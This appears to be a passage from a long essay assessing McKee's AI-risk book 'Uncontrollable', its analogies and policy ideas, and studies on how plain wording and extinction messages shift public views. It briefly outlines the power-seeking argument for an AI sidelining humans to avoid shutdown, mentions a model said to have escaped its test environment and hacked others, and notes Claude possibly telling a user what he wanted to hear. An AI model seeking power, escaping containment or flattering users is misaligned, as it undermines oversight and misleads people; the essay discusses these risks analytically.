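The two books also differ in their proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. McKee summarised their plan as stopping all AI progress, bombing data centres if necessary to enforce the ban, and forbidding anyone to own more than eight advanced AI chips without supervision. Companies were already training their best models on thousands or tens of thousands of such chips. He said he was willing to take the proposal seriously, but found no explanation of how governments, companies and billionaires would react, or what would happen to politicians whose policies crashed the economy.

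McKee, who had argued for safe innovation, preferred to find allies where he could and make gradual progress by pushing for five or ten more palatable measures. He thought this was more likely to succeed than suddenly demanding a stop, though he called both unlikely.

A sympathetic reader of the 2025 book replied that its proposal follows from its title, because if building superintelligence kills everyone, countries need an agreement not to build it. The reader added that authors who don't know how to negotiate one are right to say so and leave the details to people who do. MIRI had published a draft treaty on the book's website to coincide with the release, so some of the detail McKee found missing was available, though he expected few readers to look there. Shlegeris objected to the proposals themselves, not their vagueness, and favoured more incremental measures.

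Colbourn had made the opposite complaint about McKee almost two years earlier. *Uncontrollable* discusses a range of policies but does not call for a shutdown. Colbourn thought a global moratorium on AGI was the best option because time was running out for the alignment breakthroughs that might make one unnecessary. He conceded that some of McKee's measures, such as legal liability, recalls and safety evaluations, could amount to a moratorium if governments implemented them fully.

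McKee has said much the same about strict safety requirements, so in practice his position and Colbourn's may be closer than their slogans are. They would disagree when a company wants to build a more powerful system but cannot show that it is safe. Colbourn would forbid it. McKee proposes restricting companies whose predictions about their models fail, which partly addresses this case but doesn't settle how much evidence of safety a company must produce before it may proceed.

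## Does simplifying the argument make it easier to dismiss?

McKee's proposals were moderate, but some readers still found the book alarmist, and two of them objected to the same example.

### A phone that might explode

McKee asks readers whether they would use a phone that had a 10% chance of exploding. Almost everyone would refuse, and he wants them to be as careful with advanced AI. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in February 2024 that such metaphors seemed off-base and amounted to "unpleasant emotional needling". The same reviewer found the tone polarising, because McKee leaves no room for neutrality. In April 2025 another reviewer said that the attempts to evoke emotion often hurt the book's credibility, and gave the phone as the example. She still became more open to the argument.

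The rule behind the comparison is sound. Suppose a device brings a benefit *B* if it works and a loss *L* if it fails, and the chance of failure is *p*. On average, people are better off refusing it when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit, any chance of failure above 1% is too high. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public discusses risk, has this reasoning in its title, which means that even a small chance of a big enough disaster deserves attention.

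But the phone comparison makes the decision look easier than it is. Someone who refuses a phone that might explode gives up almost nothing, because they can use a safer one. Advanced AI might bring benefits that people can't get any other way. Peter McCluskey, who wrote the Bayesian Investor review, pointed out that even a 1% chance of AI adding centuries to human life can be worth a lot to someone who expects to die in a few years. A person can also avoid the phone's risk by refusing it, but refusing to use AI doesn't protect them from the risks that other people take.

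More seriously, the comparison gives nobody a reason to believe the 10%. McKee chooses the number for the phone and invites readers to apply it to AI. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million can agree about the phone without changing their mind about AI. McKee can reply that this person might be wrong, but someone who says 10% might be wrong too.

McKee supports his estimates with the surveys, leading figures and Metaculus forecasts he described on Clearer Thinking. Those forecasts concern when AGI will arrive, not whether it will do harm, so the surveys are more relevant. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey, whose results came out after McKee's book, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.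 The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because some researchers gave much higher numbers than the rest. A figure of 10% is therefore a reasonable summary, though only of researchers' opinions, and at least half of them gave 5% or less.

McKee didn't need to give the phone such a high chance of exploding. In May 2024, a Goodreads reviewer who liked the arguments took the main message to be that extreme threats are improbable but could be disastrous, so people should prepare. A 1% chance would have made that point just as well, since few people would use that phone either, and readers would have had to accept much less.

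### Missing steps

McCluskey thought the book's flaws reduced its value by perhaps 10% compared with an ideal book, which he said doesn't exist. He largely excused the most important flaw, the gap in the argument between misalignment and extinction. He wrote that the topic is tricky and that few upcoming decisions depend on whether AIs would treat us like pets or the way humans treated Neanderthals.

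He is probably right about modest measures such as audits, which make sense in either case. But readers also have to decide how much to give up for safety, and most would give up more to prevent extinction than to avoid a dull life. Another Goodreads reviewer complained in April 2025 that the book was only about a risk as high as that of nuclear weapons, even though "we dont actually know how" it would happen.

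McKee could have filled this gap in plain language, because the usual argument needs no technical terms. A system with almost any large goal will do better with more money, energy and computing power, and worse if someone switches it off. People need some of the same resources and may try to switch it off, so a capable system that did not care about them would have a reason to push them aside. McKee had the material, since he told Greenberg that his main alignment chapter covers power seeking. A sceptic can doubt that an AI would pursue a goal so single-mindedly, or that it would win, but more technical language would not settle either doubt.

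The surgery example has a different weakness in that it is dated. McCluskey had once worried that programmers would need to build something like Asimov's laws into machines too simple to understand them. By January 2025, he thought that AIs could understand the laws better than 90% of humans, and that developers could still at least partly change the AIs' goals. A reader who sees a chatbot handle McKee's surgery question sensibly may wrongly conclude that the alignment problem is solved, since a system can understand a rule without following it.

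McCluskey's own half-hearted test is a better warning. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how future AIs would behave under the First Law, and the behavior it predicted sounded like what an average person would do if told to obey that law. He then pressed it about projects such as curing cancer, and talked it into saying that well over 90% of rich countries' GDP would probably go to reducing harm. He wondered whether Claude was just giving the answers it expected him to want. One short conversation produced two very different readings of the same rule, and a newcomer can see why that might be a problem without any technical knowledge.

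McCluskey also criticised the comparison behind McKee's call for a moonshot programme to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". He wrote that the Apollo programme employed rocket scientists who had proved their expertise, whereas many people think they know how to make AI safe but disagree about which methods are most promising. McKee offers no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey wished he could call this a serious flaw in the book, but thought it was uncomfortably close to an accurate picture of the leading safety plans.

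McCluskey still did not dismiss the risk, but the book prompted rethinking that lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15% to 12%.

### The scenario dilemma

Greenberg told McKee that a specific, vivid story of an AI calamity is very likely to be wrong, so people can fairly object that things probably won't happen that way. But without such a story, they have only abstractions and struggle to imagine the danger. McKee agreed, and in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book he wrote that people ask how it would happen if they get no scenario, but if they get one, they find flaws in it and then disregard the larger point.

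Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, because one more thing has to come true. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps, it falls to about 11%. Yet a detailed story often feels more plausible than a vague one, as McKee noted in the same review.

An AI catastrophe can be much more likely than any single story of how it would happen. Suppose there are 50 ways for one to happen, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 0.2% chance. The chance that one of them happens is 10%. A critic who refutes one story lowers the estimate only to 9.8%.

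Critics have a much stronger case when they attack an assumption that all the stories share. Suppose the 10% comes from a 50% chance that advanced AI will have goals that conflict with ours, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who shows that the 50% should be 10% cuts the total to 2% without discussing any of the stories. McKee is right that flaws in a scenario don't refute the larger argument, but the larger argument has some flaws too.

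In *Uncontrollable*, McKee avoided the dilemma by leaving scenarios out and relying on comparisons such as the chess program. He hoped the 2025 book would contain a scenario he could recommend, but he found the one it offered too much like a story, and thought too many people already saw AI risk as science fiction. He wanted the book to start from real events, move to near-future events likely to follow, and then present a range of outcomes. This would have given critics less to attack, because the early steps would already have happened and the case would not depend on a single ending.

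### An alarming cover

McKee deliberately kept robot heads and glowing robot eyes off his cover, but he was less careful to avoid alarm in the title. He told Greenberg that he could have put a question mark after *Uncontrollable* but wanted to draw attention to the severity of the problem. He also said that the subtitle refers to a threat, not a definite outcome.

In a forum comment of 27 November 2023, McKee defended the title and cover, saying they have to be intriguing and immediately understandable. He added that the CEOs of the leading AI companies believed their product could lead to extinction, which he called "an alarming fact about the world". He said the inside of the book was "more nuanced and cautious". A Goodreads reviewer who admired the book likewise called it sober "despite the cover".

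The CEOs' belief that AI could lead to extinction justifies an alarming cover, but it doesn't justify the word "uncontrollable", because McKee himself argues only that people may not be able to control AI fully. Far more people see a cover than read the book, and those who see only the cover get the strong claim without the cautious text. Still, McKee had little other publicity, so he needed the cover to get people to notice the book before its cautious text could persuade them.

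### Experiments on plain wording

No published experiment seems to have tested McKee's book. The closest evidence on its style comes from studies in which people read easier or harder texts about science.

Research on jargon supports McKee. *Don't dumb it down* (2020), a paper on communication about COVID-19, summarises earlier experiments by Hillary Shulman and others in which technical terms made a text feel harder to process. Readers also became more likely to disregard and resist the text, even when the researchers defined the terms. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* offers the explanation that people treat ease as a sign of their own knowledge, much as students who find an exam easy assume they did well. A newcomer who meets the words "orthogonality thesis" may therefore decide that the subject is for someone else before reaching the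 definition.

Simple words don't seem to make a writer look less intelligent, either. According to research cited in *From complexity to clarity* (2024), people think scientists are more intelligent when they write "job" instead of "occupation". But using simpler words leaves an argument intact, and McKee also left out some of the steps.

*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared how lay people responded to articles for the general public and articles for experts. The 73 participants, recruited in Germany, had a range of educational backgrounds, as Alex Fradera reported for the British Psychological Society. After reading the popular articles, they trusted their own judgement more and were less keen to consult someone who knew more, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. Psychologists call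 this the *easiness effect*. It suggests that a plain account of AI risk is harder to dismiss than a technical one, but also that readers may accept it without checking, which may matter more.

The effect also appears in video. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated summaries of scientific studies in either plain or academic language. Viewers of the plain versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. Half of the participants first watched a video warning about such biases, but it made no difference to how they judged the studies.

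What readers already believe also matters. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, studied 43 German students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read two short texts that supported this view and two that contradicted it, with one easy and one difficult text in each pair. Easy wording helped only the claims that fitted what the students already believed. If the same is true of AI, plain writing will do most for readers who are already worried and least for the sceptics McKee hopes to reach. The sample was small, though, and few newcomers hold views about AI as firmly as these students held theirs about climate change.

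Scharrer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which easy wording had medium to large effects on how people judged a claim. Telling readers that a claim was controversial or that the topic was complex reduced the effect but did not remove it. McKee similarly stresses how uncertain everyone is, which may protect his readers a little from overconfidence. But easy wording also helped sources that were obviously not credible, so readers can't tell from McKee's clarity whether he is right.

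These texts were all short, but McKee's book has 354 pages. Reading it could make people more aware of what they don't know, or more sure that they have heard everything.

### Experiments on what the message claims

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how content and one kind of wording affect views of AI among 815 people in the United States. Four groups read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw language that made the software sound human, such as a remark that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the others read about "mechanisms". Across the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. That is mildly reassuring for McKee, who compares an AI system to someone tidying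 before a party, but the study didn't vary how plainly the text was written, so it doesn't show whether plain writing works.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about severe dangers from AI. There was very strong evidence that they then took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, the subject of McKee's title.

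Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, so participants had not simply dismissed the existential danger. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants still thought more likely than existential ones.

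In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah C. Wilson reports that short explainers raised both concern about AI risk and support for regulation in a pilot study with 100 participants. Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, so a larger independent test would be more convincing.

Kestin and Soares studied a longer and starker message. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers moved most:

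| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, one of its authors gave the talk, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone. Still, the blunt message did not put these newcomers off. Their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares suggest that people came away with greater clarity. The easiness effect is another possible explanation, since people can feel familiar with a subject after an hour without having mastered it.

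Messages about extinction do worse when they have to compete with messages about other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience.

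That second reason supports McKee's use of phones and pizza, though these make the explanation familiar, not the danger itself. The test also measured which messages people preferred, not what they believed afterwards. A message that ranks last of six can still change minds, as the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

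Campaigners disagree about what to do with such results. In March 2026 The AI Risk Network's podcast *For Humanity* broadcast a debate on whether to talk about extinction directly or start with the harms people already see. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports combining the two. In July and August the firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in the United States. The account that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophes. McKee had asked for a similar kind of scenario a year earlier, one that starts from real events. But the participants were judging a case for safety guardrails, and focus groups can't show how many members of the public would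 respond the same way.

Researchers could test McKee's comparisons. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a project that included 8,255 people and considered metaphors as one possible way of talking about AI. A similar study could have one group read about a phone with a 10% chance of exploding, another about a phone with a 1% chance, and a third read an argument without the phone comparison. It could then ask each group how large it thinks the risk from AI is and how much it trusts the writer.
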